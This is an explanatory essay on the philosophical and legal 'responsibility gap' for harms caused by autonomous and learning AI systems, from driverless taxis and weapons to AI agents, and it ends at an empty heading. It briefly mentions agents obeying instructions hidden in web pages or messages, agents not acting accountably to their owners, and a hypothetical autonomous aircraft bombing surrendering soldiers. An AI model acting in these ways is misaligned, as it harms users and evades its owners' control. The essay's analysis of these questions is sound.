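# The Responsibility Gap for Autonomous AI Decisions, and Designing Systems So That Someone Is Accountable

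## What responsibility means and which parts of it can go missing

A responsibility gap arises when a harm calls for someone to be held responsible, but it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias brought the term into the debate about artificial intelligence in 2004, with an argument about machines that keep learning after their makers release them. Since then, philosophers, lawyers and engineers have applied it to weapons, cars, medical software and government decisions, and more recently to AI agents, which are language-model systems that use software tools to pursue a goal over many steps. They disagree about whether such gaps exist, how much they matter and what would close them, partly because "responsibility" can mean several things.

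Suppose a driverless taxi, its passenger asleep in the back seat, turns into a side street and hits a man carrying a large mirror out of a shop, breaking his hip. The driving software's developer had tested it to the regulator's standard. The taxi firm had serviced the car on schedule and ran it only where its licence allowed, and the regulator had granted that licence after a proper review. When engineers replay the car's records, they find that the software mistook the mirror's reflection for empty road, an error none of them had thought to test for.

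People who ask who is responsible can mean different things, so different answers can all be right. The engineer who reads the records will name a cause, and the man's lawyer will name an insurer. His daughter may want neither answer. She wants somebody from the company to tell her why the car did what it did and that they are fixing it. Someone else wants to know who deserves blame, and it may be that nobody does on these facts.

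### Hart's sea captain

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart used a story about a drunken sea captain to show that "responsible" has several meanings. The captain was responsible for the safety of his passengers. He drank every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, though he blamed the winter storms. Doctors thought him responsible for his actions, the courts found him responsible for negligence, and he remains morally responsible for the deaths. Karin Boxer's chapter in Pulman's collection *Hart on Responsibility* sets out the four senses that Hart drew from the story.

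Causal responsibility means having brought about an outcome, and a storm can have it as well as a person. Role responsibility is the set of duties that come with a position. Hart counted even informal arrangements as positions, so if two friends on a climb agree that one will handle the food and the other the maps, each has a role. Capacity responsibility means having the mental powers that make a person answerable at all. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, describes these as the capacity to understand what bears on one's action and the capacity to direct one's own behaviour. Hart used liability responsibility to cover both the legal consequences and the moral blame that a person may have to bear.

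Culpability means deserving blame for a wrong, given what one intended, knew and could control. Liability means the legal duty to compensate or to undergo punishment, and some laws impose it without any finding of fault. In the taxi case, a court could order the firm to pay for the broken hip while agreeing that nobody at the firm did anything wrong.

Hart's list still leaves out what the daughter wants. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, takes up the philosopher J.R. Lucas's complaint that such accounts dwell too much on blame, when people in ordinary life more often want to understand. Gardner starts instead from what he calls basic responsibility, the ability to explain oneself by offering a justification or an excuse. The explanation need not be a good one, but it has to make sense as somebody's reasons. Gardner compares a man who is shoved into a bystander to a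 fridge, because none of the man's reasons explains the collision. Accountability turns this ability into a duty to explain and justify conduct to someone entitled to ask, and to face consequences.

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) revises Hart's list, drawing partly on Gardner's work. It keeps culpability, divides accountability into moral and public forms, and adds active responsibility, the forward-looking duty to prevent harm and serve shared goals. Active responsibility is close to Hart's role responsibility but can extend beyond a job description. A safety engineer who does everything in her contract but never considers how a mirror would affect the sensors has filled her role, yet may still have fallen short of her active responsibility. The paper drops causal responsibility and capacity as separate categories, which seems right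 for this subject because every crash has causes and the people who build driverless cars are still capable of reasoning when the car drives itself.

### When blame is fair

Culpability has stricter conditions than the other senses of responsibility, and much of the argument about responsibility gaps is about those conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives two that philosophers usually treat as individually necessary and jointly sufficient. The control condition requires that the person had suitable control over the act or its outcome. The knowledge condition requires that the person knew, or should have known, what the act involved or risked.

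In the entry's example, John presses a wall button that he thinks is a light switch. It starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks an arm. John had full control over his finger but did not know what he was doing. His ignorance normally excuses him, unless it is his own fault, for example because he threw away the fitness centre's instruction booklet unread or walked past a warning sign above the button.

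Philosophers disagree about how much a person must foresee to be responsible. Some require a belief that an event of this very kind might happen, while others require only a belief that someone might get hurt. Any developer of driverless cars knows that some of them will eventually injure someone, so on the looser view the taxi's engineers cannot plead ignorance, though they may still have a justification if putting the cars on the road was reasonable. On the stricter view, they are excused because they did not foresee an accident involving a mirror. The usual standard is reasonable foreseeability, so the question becomes whether a competent engineer would have thought of mirrors, given that reflective shop windows are common.

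The difficulty with control is when a person must have it. Suppose a driver who knows he has epilepsy has a seizure at the wheel and hits a cyclist. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, argues that he is responsible even though he had no control over the car at that moment, because he understood the risk and chose to drive. By the same reasoning, the taxi firm's control over its decision to send the car out could be enough. The chapter allows that a gap may still open where nobody could have foreseen the consequences. If that is correct, the knowledge condition matters more than the image of a runaway machine suggests.

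### Acting alone, learning and being opaque

In this report, an autonomous system is a machine that selects and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Moral philosophers use "autonomy" to mean a person's capacity to act on her own thoughts and motives, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) warns against confusing the two senses. A driverless taxi is autonomous only in the first sense. European law requires even less independence. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) find "some degree of independence" even in an expert system that turns a person's input into a recommendation without acting on it.

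How much a machine does alone is partly a design choice. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, rank agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. In their example, a user asks an agent for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI, and the agent has the same model and tools at every level. When the user is an operator, the user plans the work and the agent suggests search queries. When the user is a consultant, the agent draws up the plan, does the reading and asks the user for preferences and corrections. The agent is equally capable in both cases. Most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, according to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026), but a high score on them is weak evidence of how closely anyone was watching. Because autonomy is partly a design choice, when an agent acts without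 approval, a developer or deployer (whoever puts the system into service) has usually decided that it should, and can be asked why.

A system can act autonomously without learning while in use. Nearly all modern AI learns during training, before release. Fewer systems keep changing once in use, a feature the European Commission calls adaptiveness and does not require for a system to count as AI. The robotaxi company Waymo describes its system as in control from pickup to destination. When heavy fog in San Francisco gave its cars trouble, Waymo (2023) tested a newer software release against the same scenario and found that it coped. A car that improves only through such releases can drive itself without learning on the road.

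A system is opaque when the people who rely on it cannot tell why it produced a given output. An opaque system need not act on its own. Software that reads medical scans may be opaque even to its designers, but a doctor still makes the diagnosis. Commercial secrecy, like complexity, can make a system opaque. Judges in several American states have used scores of a defendant's risk of reoffending without fully understanding how the scores were calculated, partly because the algorithm was proprietary, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

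These features weaken different conditions for blame. Acting without approval mainly weakens people's control at the moment of harm. Learning in use weakens their knowledge, since the machine may no longer behave as it did when it passed its tests. Opacity also weakens knowledge, and it leaves people unable to give an explanation afterwards, even when no one is trying to blame them.

### The four gaps

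According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, the culpability gap opens because AI makes events harder to predict and control, which gives people new, legitimate excuses. Their example is an avoidable road crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented. A single automated car, they note, involves a driver, a manufacturer, suppliers of digital systems and of machine learning, other drivers whose data feed the system, and agencies that set standards, regulate traffic and license drivers. They worry that people who can regularly escape blame have less reason to take care, and that victims with no proper target for their anger may look for a scapegoat.

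A gap in moral accountability arises when people cannot meet the ordinary expectation that they explain their actions to others who ask. Opaque software and complicated chains of decisions both make this harder. For example, a doctor who uses an AI system for diagnosis may be unable to tell her patient the reasons for the result. Her accountability seems only partly lost, because she can still say why she trusted the tool, how often it is right and what she checked herself, which by Gardner's standard is an intelligible account of her own conduct. But she cannot explain why this patient's scan came back positive, which is probably what the patient asked.

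Public accountability binds officials and public bodies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci follow the political scientist Mark Bovens in defining it as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can question and judge that conduct, and the actor may face consequences. The gap in public accountability has organisational causes as much as technical ones. Case officers who met citizens face to face once had wide discretion. Digital systems have moved much of that discretion to the programmers who translate legislation into software and the analysts who handle the data, many of whom work for private contractors that voters cannot question. In *Automating Inequality*, Virginia Eubanks describes contractors who were unable or unwilling to explain errors in the systems that some American states used to allocate welfare benefits.

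A gap in active responsibility arises when people who could prevent harm do not see it as their job, or see it but lack the skill or the will. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a technology manager who sincerely believes that her products benefit the public and that their effects on privacy or political freedom are not her concern. They also describe soldiers who know the law of war but have too little training on a new AI weapon to keep within it, or cannot resist pressure from their superiors. This is a gap in a looser sense than the others, since the manager does have a duty and is neglecting it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* makes the related point that developers' duties grow heavier when a machine's decisions are hard to predict. If the manager ought to have known better, she can be blamed for her failure, so an accident that seemed to be no one's fault may turn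 out to be the fault of someone who neglected a duty beforehand.

Closing one of these gaps does not necessarily close the others. Suppose the law makes the taxi firm pay regardless of fault, and its insurer settles within a month. That deals with liability, but it doesn't make anyone blameworthy, so any gap in culpability remains. The daughter also still has no explanation if the software company treats the car's records as trade secrets. If the company instead opens the records and sends its chief engineer to talk to her, she gets an explanation, which may well confirm that no one was at fault. Even then, taxis will keep driving at mirrors until someone takes on the job of preventing it.

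Proposed remedies also tend to address only some of the gaps. *AUDITA* (2026) proposes certified audits after something goes wrong among several interacting AI systems. These audits are meant to provide the evidence needed to judge culpability and public accountability, but not to address the other two gaps.

### Gaps without learning machines

According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, bureaucracies and companies produced such gaps first. A large organisation can do harm that no single member intended, foresaw or could have stopped, which is known as the problem of many hands. Software made this problem worse well before machine learning spread. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients over two years in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The software had errors, but there was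 also inadequate testing, exaggerated claims of reliability, a bad interface and poor follow-up of accident reports. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, concluded that it was hard to blame any one person.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, however, distinguishes responsibility that is hard to place from responsibility that is absent. When many people contributed to a harm, several may be responsible, and the difficulty is finding out who and to what extent. In a true gap, no one is responsible. The Therac-25 looks like a case of the first kind, since people could have tested it better and responded properly to the early reports. The older cases are therefore stronger evidence that organisations can leave victims without an answer than that organisations can do wrong with nobody culpable.

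Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that AI mainly adds opacity and unpredictability, which make it harder for any individual inside the organisation to meet the conditions of intention, foresight and control. Even without AI, a welfare office could be evasive about the reasons for a decision, but if the decision came from a contractor's opaque system, the official handling the case may not know the reasons.

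## The argument that no one is responsible for what a learning machine does

The debate began with an argument about unpredictability. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias starts from how people ordinarily divide responsibility for machines. A manufacturer states, usually in a manual, what the machine will do. An operator who follows the manual takes over control of the machine and responsibility for it. If the machine departs from its specification, responsibility returns to the manufacturer. In his example, someone who burns his house down with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects a candle to explode.

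Learning machines, he argues, upset this arrangement. His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A person can justly bear responsibility for what a machine does only if she had enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose among alternatives.
2. The makers of learning machines progressively lose this control, because the machines' behaviour comes to depend on what they learn in use.
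3. Operators cannot make up the loss, because in more and more cases they cannot supervise the machine, either in principle or at a bearable cost.
4. Society will not give these machines up, because simpler programs cannot do the same work.
5. So there is a growing class of machine actions for which no one can justly bear responsibility.

The argument depends mainly on the premises about control. If they hold, any use of such machines leaves some actions for which no one is responsible, and society's refusal to give the machines up only makes the problem unavoidable. There is also an unlisted assumption that responsibility requires control over the particular harmful action, and most of the replies attack it.

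Matthias treats moral and legal responsibility together, although strict liability can make a company pay even when it is not at fault. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci read him as describing a gap in culpability, and his argument is strongest when read that way.

### How makers lose control

Matthias describes the loss as a gradual change in the programmer's job. A programmer who writes every instruction herself can inspect, explain and correct the program, so she is responsible for its errors. In an expert system, which draws conclusions from stored rules, she no longer sets the order of the steps, but she can still read the rules. A neural network has no readable rules. Training adjusts numerical weights, and she can find out what the network has learned only by giving it test inputs and watching the results.

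In reinforcement learning, a system improves by trial and error. If the trials continue while the system is in use, it keeps changing, which removes even that check. Its errors are also part of how it learns. In genetic programming, a simulated process of evolution writes the program. Software agents and robots act where their makers cannot watch them, so a maker may learn of a fault too late to step in.

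Matthias illustrates the result with four cases. In the first, a technician on Earth steers a Mars rover by radio, with signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm. Matthias says that nobody is responsible and that society bears the cost. He then supposes that the rover steers itself, using stored images of the ground it has crossed and a record of how hard each stretch was. If this rover falls into a hole, the technician can say that she gave no command. The programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the rover relied on data it had gathered on Mars.

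Matthias imagines an adaptive lift system that learns the traffic in an office tower. During a week-long conference on the 34th floor, for example, it should keep idle lifts waiting there, and afterwards it should stop. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and missing his meeting costs a great deal of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach a minimum, but could not have predicted this wait. Matthias also imagines an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that learns that galloping saves battery power and runs into a small child.

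Matthias's remaining case is a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images where no senior pathologist is available. Its makers have set it to treat doubtful cells as cancerous, so it rarely misses a cancer but badly frightens some healthy patients. He says that the programmer has done his best and that society has accepted the risk for the benefits.

The cancer program is weak evidence for the argument. It could make the same mistakes without learning anything after release, and its makers knew it would raise false alarms because they chose that kind of mistake over a worse one. If nobody is to blame for a false alarm, that is mainly because the choice was sensible, rather than because the makers lost control of the program.

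Matthias accepts that no one is responsible when the technician loses the rover in a storm, so he also needs a reason to be troubled when the rover's own software does the steering. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's 2019 definition supplies one. On his account, a responsibility gap exists when something that can act but cannot bear moral responsibility does a thing, no one is responsible for it, and a person who had done the same thing would have been. A human lift attendant who ignored the executive for half an hour would have to answer for it, while a sandstorm would not.

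The claim that makers lose control also goes further than the cases support. An engineer who never imagined that the robot dog would learn to gallop could still have capped its speed. The lift company could have added a rule that no call waits longer than five minutes, whatever the system learns. With limits like these, makers can restrict a machine's range of behaviour without predicting any particular action, so the choice is not simply between accepting learning machines and giving them up. But a slower dog or a less flexible lift may be worth less, and an engineer can only limit what she has thought of measuring.

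Matthias's argument is stronger on supervision. No operator can follow 16 lifts in a 90-floor building in real time, and if every clinic had an expert to check the cancer program's diagnoses, nobody would need the program. But a clinic could send one image in fifty to a distant pathologist. This would not save a patient who got a wrong diagnosis today, but the clinic would learn within weeks that something had gone wrong. If it carried on regardless, it could hardly claim that it had no control.

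### Weapons that choose their targets

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applied the argument to war. Matthias wanted morality and law to adapt to the gap, but Sparrow drew the harsher conclusion that armies should not use weapons that create one.

Sparrow imagines a pilotless aircraft, directed by advanced AI, that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their arms and are clearly surrendering. The aircraft has identified its target correctly and has reasons for the attack, perhaps that prisoners take resources to guard, but none that could justify the killing. A human pilot who did the same would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow argues that fighting justly requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths. He thinks respect for an enemy demands at least this, and that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He accepts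 that accidents happen in any war, but he objects to a type of weapon that would typically leave nobody responsible.

Sparrow considers the programmers first. They are at fault if they were negligent, but if they warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong people, the army took on that risk. The weapon's choices also reflect the programmers' work less as it learns from experience. Sparrow compares holding them responsible to holding parents responsible for the actions of children who have left home.

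The obvious alternative is to hold the officer who sent the weapon responsible. A commander who orders long-range artillery fire is responsible for the shells that land off target, and Sparrow accepts the comparison for weapons that are merely unpredictable. He rejects it for a weapon that really chooses its own targets, because the commander's orders would influence what it does without determining it. The remaining candidate is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that people could hold it responsible only if they could punish it, which would require it to be capable of suffering that others could take seriously. A machine like that would be a moral person, and an army would gain nothing by sending it to die in place of its soldiers.

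Sparrow's argument therefore needs a machine that is independent enough that its commander is not responsible for what it does, but not independent enough to be responsible itself. He compares it to a child soldier, who makes his own decisions without fully understanding their moral weight. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, think the comparison counts against his argument. The Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in central Africa and armed them, and nobody doubts that its leader, Joseph Kony, is responsible for the killings they carried out. A person can also be responsible without having an evil purpose. Someone who gives a learner the car keys and lets her drive off alone is negligent, even if she is nearly competent.

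Simpson and Müller accept that a responsibility gap can arise with children. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys in Britain abducted and murdered a toddler, James Bulger. If their parents could not reasonably have foreseen anything like it, no one was fully responsible for his death. The boys were no more independent than many child soldiers, but Kony gave children weapons knowing what would follow.

*Killer Robots* is therefore right that something can act for its own reasons and still be unfit to take the blame. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* objects that the notion of machine autonomy behind the argument is incoherent. That seems too strong, since ten-year-olds act for their own reasons and are still unfit to take the blame. But a machine's independence does not excuse the people who deployed it. They need a further excuse, such as that they could not have foreseen what it would do. A commander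 whose weapon had passed long and honest testing would have a better claim to that excuse than Kony or the careless driving teacher.

### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

A drunk driver may be unable to steer by the time he hits someone, but people still blame him because he was sober when he decided to drink and drive. Philosophers call this tracing, and it also explains why the driver with epilepsy was responsible for hitting the cyclist. A New York court reasoned similarly in *Decina*, a real case of that kind. According to *Proximate Cause in Moore's Act and Crime* (2022), the court found that the driver's bodily movements at the time of the accident were not acts, but that starting to drive was.

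Releasing a learning machine is also an act, and the people who do it are usually in full control of their own actions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that a trained commander can be culpable for knowingly sending an unpredictable system on a mission in which it unlawfully kills civilians. They say the same of a car company manager, or the head of a road safety agency, who lets a vehicle onto public roads knowing that no one can adequately predict its behaviour. They are less sure about the engineers, who have less power over such decisions.

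Matthias anticipates this reply in a footnote. He grants that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts if its manual did not properly advertise the dangers, but he calls this "a different point" and adds that there may have been no safer system to sell. It is a different point if the question is who made the executive wait that morning. But the executive may have a good complaint against a company that knew its lifts would sometimes strand people and did not disclose it, and he can make it without showing that anyone controlled the lift.

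Tracing has its own difficulty, which Vargas (2005) connects to the knowledge condition in *The Trouble with Tracing*. When philosophers trace an action back to an earlier choice, they often find that the person could not have foreseen the action when making the choice. In one of Vargas's examples, a teenager named Jeff sets out to become a jerk because it seems to make boys popular. Years later, as a manager, he lays people off with casual cruelty. At fifteen, Jeff could not have foreseen those layoffs, so it is unclear how his choice then can make him responsible for them.

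Fischer and Tognazzini (2009), in *The Truth about Tracing*, defend the idea by describing the outcome more broadly. A fifteen-year-old cannot foresee a particular meeting with particular employees, but he can foresee that becoming a jerk will lead him to treat some people badly. By the same reasoning, people could blame the maker of the robot dog, who could have foreseen that a heavy toy that changes its own gait might knock someone over. But this reasoning leads towards the looser view of foresight, and if foreseeing that "something may go wrong" were enough, nobody could ever plead ignorance about any machine.

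Even when the harm was foreseeable, tracing blame back to an earlier choice works only if that choice was a bad one. A drunk driver has no good reason to drive, but a rural clinic with no pathologist has an excellent reason to use the cancer program. In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) argue that there are no responsibility gaps, because either the harm is blameless or the blame belongs indirectly to designers, manufacturers, regulators or others who helped to bring the machine into use. If this is true of every harm, it resolves the puzzle about blame, but it leaves open how many harms are blameless.

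### What a commander controls

Tracing allows people to be responsible for things that were out of their control when they happened. Himmelreich instead keeps the rule that responsibility requires control and asks what the commander of an autonomous weapon controls.

His definition of control is demanding. A commander controls an outcome if there is an order she could give such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur if she gave it and would not occur if she did not. Suppose she orders a drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and then loses contact with it. She does not control whether it bombs one particular truck, because in many similar situations the same order would lead it to bomb a different truck or nothing at all. But she does control whether the region is exposed to the risk of bombing, since that risk exists only if she sends the drone.

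Himmelreich compares her with a killer who has two captives and a machine that will kill one of them at random. The killer does not control which captive dies, but nobody would accept that as an excuse. Because the killer's intentions are wicked, Himmelreich adds a case in which the person in charge means well. The head of a mountain rescue team sends rangers to reach an injured climber. Everyone knows the danger, and both the climber and a ranger die. The head of the team may have done nothing wrong but still has to answer for the decision, and perhaps apologise.

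This is a good reply to the claim that the commander isn't responsible because she lacks control, but it falls short of what Sparrow asked for. Control over the risk is little more than control over whether to send the drone. It makes the commander answerable for taking a risk. Whether she is also to blame depends, as Himmelreich says, on such things as the evidence she had and the duties of her role. If she was careful, the surrendering soldiers' families may get an explanation but find no one culpable.

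Himmelreich thinks the commander's remaining excuse, ignorance, will seldom succeed. Anyone can foresee that a weapon will sometimes hit the wrong people, and armies test their weapons and tell commanders how often the weapons fail. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) likewise argues that the ethical problem is behaviour that is not predictable enough. It adds that an AI system's records of what it considered and rejected can provide evidence against the commander. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke considers the whole chain of command, not just the individual officer. This matters because the officer who launches a weapon may have had no say in buying it or approving its tests.

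### Foreseeing the harm but not the victim

Suppose a system errs once in every 10,000 decisions and will make 5 million decisions in its first year. The expected number of errors is 5,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 500. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is about 22, so the actual number will almost certainly be between 430 and 570. The chance of no errors that year is about e⁻⁵⁰⁰, which is effectively zero.

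The maker therefore knows before release that the system will make mistakes and, if those mistakes are harmful, that some people will be hurt. This gives the maker a weaker claim to ignorance than the drunk driver, who will probably get home without hitting anyone. But each person who faces a single decision has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a victim, and the maker cannot predict who the victims will be.

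In another footnote, Matthias imagines being given a figure of this kind, that 97% of lifts operate within 1% of their best performance. He replies that this is no guarantee against errors and so does not usefully answer the question of responsibility. He is right that the figure cannot explain why the lift failed the executive, and that nobody could have used it to prevent that failure. But it does bear on blame, since someone who poisons one bottle of milk in 10,000 cannot defend himself by saying he had no idea who would drink it.

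The poisoner and the maker may know equally well that someone will suffer, but the maker may have a better defence. If people doing the same work err once in 5,000 decisions, the system cuts errors from about 1,000 a year to 500, and the maker has a strong case. That case is much weaker if another month of testing would have halved the errors again. The victims can then reasonably ask why the company didn't wait, even though no one can tell which of them the delay would have spared.

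Real systems are messier than the example, partly because someone has to measure the error rate. A maker who runs 10,000 trials and sees no errors can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which would still allow 1,500 errors in the year. A maker who releases the system on that evidence accepts this uncertainty as well as the risk.

The errors may also share a cause. A program that makes five million decisions will tend to repeat a mistake whenever the same conditions recur, more than different people making those decisions would. All 500 errors might fall on patients with one rare condition. The overall error rate doesn't show how the errors are distributed or how bad each will be, so a maker can know roughly how many accidents to expect and still be surprised by the kind that occurs.

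The calculation is least reliable when a system keeps learning in use, because a rate of 1 in 10,000 measured in tests describes the system only as it was then. Matthias's argument is strongest here, since the maker may be unable to foresee either the kind or the amount of harm. Even so, the maker knows in advance that the test results will go out of date, and can choose to keep testing, limit what the system may learn, or not release it.

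### Failures that a society accepts

If the maker could foresee the harm, the argument depends on whether the risk was acceptable. Simpson and Müller use the example of a bridge, which has to meet a required standard of reliability that they call its tolerance level. It might have to last 100 years, in temperatures from −20 to 50°C, carrying vehicles of up to 5 tons. If it collapses under a 7-ton truck, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the engineer used too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible, and probably the inspector as well. But no one is at fault for the deaths if the bridge falls after rain of a severity expected once in 300 years, and making it strong enough would have taken money from better uses.

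Their comparison with medicines is closer to machine learning. Suppose the antimalarial drug mefloquine should cause hallucinations in no more than 1 patient in 1,000. Only figures for many patients can show whether the drug meets that standard. The company knew that some patients would suffer and may owe them compensation, but it is not blameworthy if the drug meets the standard and is worth having overall. Simpson and Müller thus accept that robots could kill civilians with nobody to blame, but deny that this alone makes it wrong to use them.

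They do not think a lower death toll is enough to justify a risk. In an example they take from the philosopher James Lenman, 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so about 40 will die. One policy halves everyone's risk, leaving 20 expected deaths. Another cuts the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the remaining million. The second policy leaves 11 expected deaths, but the million people at higher risk have good reason to object because it makes them less safe for other people's benefit.

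Autonomous weapons would remove the risk to one side's soldiers and leave some risk to the other side's civilians. Simpson and Müller think this can be fair if the civilians face less risk than they would from an all-human army, and if that risk is as low as technically feasible. Nobody could then complain of being worse off than before, although some would gain more than others.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable but call this solution close to question-begging, because the dispute is over whether anyone can say what reasonable care means for an AI system. Engineers know what it means for a bridge, but an AI system's behaviour also depends on users and on data from elsewhere. They also worry that a standard of technical feasibility leaves the decision to engineers, who may sincerely believe that they did all anyone could expect when the public would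 judge otherwise.

Simpson and Müller can answer part of this, because they give public authorities a duty to set the standard and blame them if they fail to regulate. They also have the stronger argument about opacity, since regulators have long licensed drugs on the basis of trials without fully knowing how they work. But a drug's formula does not change after approval. A licence for a system that learns in use would also have to cover the learning, with limits on what may change and a duty to keep measuring. Comparisons with bridges and drugs offer little help in setting those limits.

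### What survives for AI agents

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies Matthias's reasoning to current AI agents. It argues that an agent may commit a crime for which no one is responsible, because developers, deployers and users all lack complete control over what the agent does, and the agent itself cannot bear legal responsibility. But Matthias was writing about machines that keep learning in use, and he expected useful technology to stop separating training from operation. Language models have mostly kept the two separate. Their weights usually stay fixed between releases, so a developer can test the same model that customers will use, and investigators can run it again after an accident.

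An agent's behavior can vary even when its weights are fixed, because it also depends on the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the text the agent has already produced, the results its tools return and messages from other agents. If the agent keeps notes from one task to the next, it can adapt to a user without any change to its weights. Matthias's observation that control passes from the programmer to the environment therefore still holds, though for a different reason. The developer knows which model is running but can test it in only a tiny share of the situations it will encounter.

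Small error rates matter more in long tasks. If an agent errs once in 10,000 steps and a task takes 200 steps, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰, or about 2%. Over 25,000 such tasks, or five million steps, roughly 495 tasks will contain an error. A deployer who knows the error rate per step can calculate this in advance. The consequences of an error are harder to foresee because they depend on whether the agent can only draft an email or can also send it and make payments. The deployer usually chooses those permissions, so it is natural to trace blame to that choice.

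*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) instead gives the end user final responsibility for using the whole chain of model, agent and tools. This is fair to a user who ignored a clear warning, but less fair to one who asked for help with her inbox and could not have known how the agent would treat an instruction hidden in a message, when the developer may have known about that weakness for months.

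*Agents of Chaos* (2026) finds that people tend to hold an agent's owner responsible, but that agents do not reliably act as if they were accountable to their owner. When agents trigger one another's actions, responsibility spreads across owners, users and designers, and the paper does not settle how to divide it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) adds the case of an agent with no identifiable owner. Somebody presumably launched it, so there may be a culpable person whom no one can find. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes separating such gaps in knowledge from cases in which control itself is misaligned.

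Matthias's conclusion still holds for some harms by AI agents, but for a narrower class than he described. No competent developer or deployer would have anticipated that kind of harm, and they must have had good reason to release the system and have tested and limited it carefully. Which harms qualify also changes over time. The first developer whose agent obeyed a command hidden in a web page may have had an excuse, but a developer who does nothing about such attacks once they are common knowledge does not.

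## Whether it matters if no one is to blame

Even if no one is to blame for a harm, because everyone involved was careful, had good reason to use the machine and could not have foreseen this kind of accident, the law can still compensate the victims. Friedman (2024), in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, finds that philosophers who accept that responsibility gaps exist disagree about how worrying they are. One worry is that victims and the public want someone punished. Another is that people will take less care if nobody can blame them. A third, less practical concern is that blame is how people show respect for the rules they share.

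### The wish to punish

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), John Danaher starts from evidence that people are natural retributivists, who want wrongdoers to suffer because they deserve it and not only to prevent further wrongs. In experiments, people will give up their own money to punish someone who has broken a group's rules. Many say that punishment should deter, but they choose punishments based on what the offender deserves. As robots do more of the world's work, they will cause a larger share of injuries. Robots lack the understanding and intentions needed to deserve punishment, and Danaher expects that their makers often will not deserve it either. People will then want to punish someone but find no suitable person, which he calls a retribution gap.

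Danaher's retribution gap is wider than the responsibility gap Matthias described, because it can exist even when somebody is culpable, if nobody deserves a punishment that matches the harm. Danaher holds that only intention, recklessness or gross negligence deserves retribution, so an engineer who was merely careless does not deserve it. Because of the problem of many hands, each member of a large team may also deserve only a little blame for a death that seems to warrant much more.

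Danaher thinks a gap in deserved punishment is harder to close than a gap in compensation. Strict liability or an insurance fund can compensate victims, but neither makes anybody deserve prison. After the 2008 financial crisis, fines on banks did not satisfy the many people who wanted individual bankers to suffer.

Danaher concedes that a strict retributivist would see no gap, since nobody who deserves punishment is escaping it. He worries about what people may do when their wish to punish goes unsatisfied. They may punish someone who does not deserve it or stop trusting courts that never seem to find a culprit, and some may turn to vigilantism. He adds that opponents of retribution could use these cases to argue that punishment should aim only at reducing harm, which not everyone would regret.

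A legislature could give people someone to blame by treating the senior managers of a robotics company like military commanders, who can be guilty of their troops' crimes. Danaher thinks this might work if managers knew the rule in advance, but he cites the case of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita as a warning. The United States executed Yamashita in 1946 for atrocities by his troops in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he may not have known about them. Many people think the sentence was unjust.

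Kraaijeveld (2019), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, replies that the wish to punish may not deserve to be satisfied. He borrows an argument from the philosopher Isaac Wiegman. Anger evolved because punishing people had useful effects, such as deterring them from repeating the offense. But an angry person feels that the offender deserves to suffer whatever the effects. If people have this feeling only because acting on it was useful, it is poor evidence that punishment is right apart from its usefulness. Kraaijeveld concludes that people should learn to control the wish, much as they can with an unconscious racial bias. He suggests rehearsing a rule, so that when people hear of a robot doing harm with no one to blame, they automatically think that retribution is not the right response.

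Kraaijeveld illustrates the danger of misplaced retribution with a case from Arizona, where a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in 2018. People near Phoenix later threw rocks at Waymo's self-driving vans and slashed their tyres. Kraaijeveld admits that nobody can be certain the attackers wanted retribution, but if they did, they directed it at a company that had nothing to do with the crash.

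He does not need the evolutionary argument. It would equally undermine the feeling that a murderer deserves to suffer, so believers in retribution will resist it. But they already agree that nobody should punish people who don't deserve it, and that is enough to condemn the attacks on Waymo's vans. Danaher's practical concern is harder to answer. One person can rehearse a rule for restraining her anger, but a government cannot count on a whole public to do so, and it would be strange to ask this of a victim's family. If J.R. Lucas is right that people often want to understand more than they want to blame, an honest explanation may help the family more.

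### Whom people blame when a machine does harm
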